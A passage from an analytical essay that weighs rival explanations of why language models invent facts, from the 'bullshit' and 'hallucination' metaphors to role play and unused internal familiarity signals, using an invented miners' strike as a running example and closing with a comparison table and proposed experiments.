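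One reply from each month is weak evidence for a new check. Since models choose words partly at random, the October version might have denied the fall on another attempt. OpenAI might also have trained the model to decline unfamiliar stories about public figures, which wouldn't require any step that assesses whether the story is true. The familiarity signals also hardly amount to assessing a claim, since they respond to a name before the model has written any claim about it. Yet in Claude 3.5 Haiku they influence whether the model answers at all, so its replies depend on more than what sounds right. A defender of Hicks and colleagues could fairly answer that familiarity isn't truth, since a model becomes familiar with a false event if its training data describe it often enough.

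In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) rejects the term "bullshit" altogether and thinks that replies such as Fisher's don't fully answer the argument on its own terms. In a shorter article, *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025), he argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter needs an ulterior motive. An actor rehearsing a script, for example, is indifferent to its truth but isn't bullshitting. He adds that models can track truth indirectly, as a compass helps people find geographic north by responding to a magnetic field. For example, the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true.

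The compass comparison explains Dock Hill better than Routledge's own example does. A compass beside a large magnet still settles on a direction, and nothing in the needle's behaviour shows that it no longer points north. Indirect tracking works only when the training data contain information about the event. Without that information, some year is still the most probable continuation of "The Dock Hill miners' strike of", but its probability reflects other strikes.

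More recent versions of the bullshit account focus on training. *The Polite Liar* (2025) defends "bullshit without bullshitter", which arises when a system is rewarded for sounding convincing whether or not it is accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a Bullshit Index to measure a model's indifference to truth, and reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback is associated with greater indifference and more true but misleading statements. These versions predict that models will differ because developers reward different things, but they need not predict that post-training always makes invention worse. In the small Gemma model that Ferrando and colleagues studied, post-training seems to have linked an existing signal for unknown names to refusals.

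### Whether the mistake needs a mental name

"Hallucination" and "confabulation" also compare a model to a mind. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that these terms and "bullshitting" all fail as metaphors. They say a metaphor can fail because the two things compared are too different, because their parts can't be matched up, or because the thing used to explain the other is unclear.

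They find all three faults in "hallucination". Researchers define the term in many ways, only a conscious perceiver can hallucinate, and hallucination happens in perception, whereas a chatbot produces language. Some writers prefer "confabulation", which suggests filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive. In the strict sense used by philosophers of memory, a person confabulates when they seem to remember something from their own past that has no connection with anything that happened to them. A chatbot has no personal past to misremember, so its account of Dock Hill doesn't meet this definition, though it seems close. Pantsar and Fabry object to Hicks and colleagues' view on the grounds that even soft bullshit presupposes an agenda. In reply to the argument for hard bullshit, they say that describing a program as if it had intentions doesn't give it any, and that its developers' intentions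 are a separate subject.

Pantsar and Fabry prefer plain words such as "inaccurate" and "factually incorrect". In the abstract of a later version of their paper, published in the journal *Synthese*, they write that they discuss two metaphors, hallucinating and bullshitting, but reach the same conclusion.

Their standard seems too strict for a term that researchers define before using. Readers of Kalai and colleagues' definition of hallucinations as plausible falsehoods don't need to suppose that a model sees things. The plain words also blur a distinction, because "factually incorrect" covers both a date that a model learned from a misprint and a date it made up. The phrase is too strong, too, for a strike that nobody has shown to be fictitious. "Unsupported" is just as plain and fits the claims about Dock Hill better.

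Pantsar and Fabry are more persuasive about what a metaphor leads people to expect. "Hallucination" suggests a breakdown in a process that normally reports what is there. But the model used the same process to write about the Samuel Commission and the Dock Hill strike, without any breakdown.

### Playing the expert

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, suggest that a chatbot plays a character. The prompt sets up a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character plausibly would. This framing is meant to let people use words like "believes" without taking them literally. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that it permits human-like descriptions "with a degree of impunity".

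They warn that even comparing the model to an actor is misleading, because an actor studies one part in advance. They prefer to compare it to an improviser, and illustrate the difference with twenty questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user has the model regenerate that last reply, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. In the same way, the cause of the Dock Hill strike isn't settled anywhere until the model writes "house coal".

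Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can produce a falsehood. It may make something up. It may play a truthful character while its parameters contain wrong information, as when a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup still names France as champion. Or it may play a deceiver. To separate the first two, they propose generating the reply many times, since made-up answers should vary widely while mistaken ones should stay much the same.

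The chance that two independent runs give the same year is the sum of the squared probabilities. With the invented probabilities for the six years listed for the strike, this is 0.22² + 0.18² + 0.11² + 0.09² + 0.07² + 0.06², or about 0.11, and the less likely tokens would add a little. Two runs would therefore agree roughly one time in nine. If a model had learned a misprint and gave that wrong year with a probability of 0.9, two runs would agree at least 81 per cent of the time.

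Agreement across runs doesn't always indicate stored information, though. Under greedy decoding, every run would give 1984. Training can also narrow a model's choices until it nearly always gives the same unsupported answer. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects their account.

Role play easily explains the effect of wording. A knowledgeable person asked whether a strike happened might well say no, but a character consulted as an expert on the strike ought to know when it ended. Lindsey and colleagues' questions about the unknown Michael Batkin are stronger evidence because the researchers varied the role more directly. Haiku named a sport for Batkin when it continued a bare sentence, but not in a chat, where it plays an assistant.

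The account's weakness is that almost any reply suits some character. A cautious archivist would abstain and a boastful tour guide would not, so the account explains the differences between developers only if we can choose the character after seeing the results. A fairer test would choose the characters first, by having one model play an archivist and a tour guide, asking it about the same invented strikes in each role, and comparing how often it abstains.

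### Information that the model doesn't use

The fifth view is based on cases like Galeone and colleagues' small Gemma model, which made up answers about names that a probe could identify as invented. On this view, a model uses the internal signal that the probe detects when asked directly whether an event happened, but often doesn't when asked for the event's date. It explains differences between developers' models by how strongly training has connected this signal to the reply.

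A probe shows what a researcher can extract from a model, which may be more than the model can use. Experiments that strengthen the signal are better evidence of what the model uses. But Galeone and colleagues adjusted the signal they strengthened towards words of refusal, so part of the effect may have come from promoting refusals, although the model did not start refusing indiscriminately.

The table lists the explanations alongside the three results. It lists Fisher's account separately from that of Hicks and colleagues because their predictions differ.

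| Explanation | Denies the event when asked, describes it when assumed | Models differ widely | Activations track familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form without meaning | Compatible, but people do it too | Not explained | Compatible |
| Formal without full functional competence | Only partly explained | Expected | Compatible |
| Bullshit by design (Hicks and colleagues) | Expected | Not explained | Awkward if replies depend on it |
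| Bullshit for want of a check (Fisher) | Expected if nothing checks the premise | Expected | Compatible |
| Role play | Expected | Expected only if training changes the role | Compatible |
| Unused information | Expected | Expected if training affects its use | The view's starting point |

The familiarity signals are the least useful evidence for choosing between explanations. They count against the idea that a model's replies depend only on what sounds right, but they are compatible with every other explanation, and they can't independently test the view that researchers based on them. The differences between developers' models are more useful because they rule out any explanation that relies only on what all language models have in common. The effect of wording favours explanations in which the request influences how the model uses the information it has.

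Role play and unused information both fit that description, and they may describe different parts of one process. The chat format could lead the model to play an assistant that admits ignorance, while the familiarity signal determines when that assistant treats something as unknown. Researchers could test both together by asking a model about invented strikes and obscure real ones in two roles, with and without strengthening the signal. If the role mattered only when the signal was weak, both accounts would be needed to explain the model's answers.
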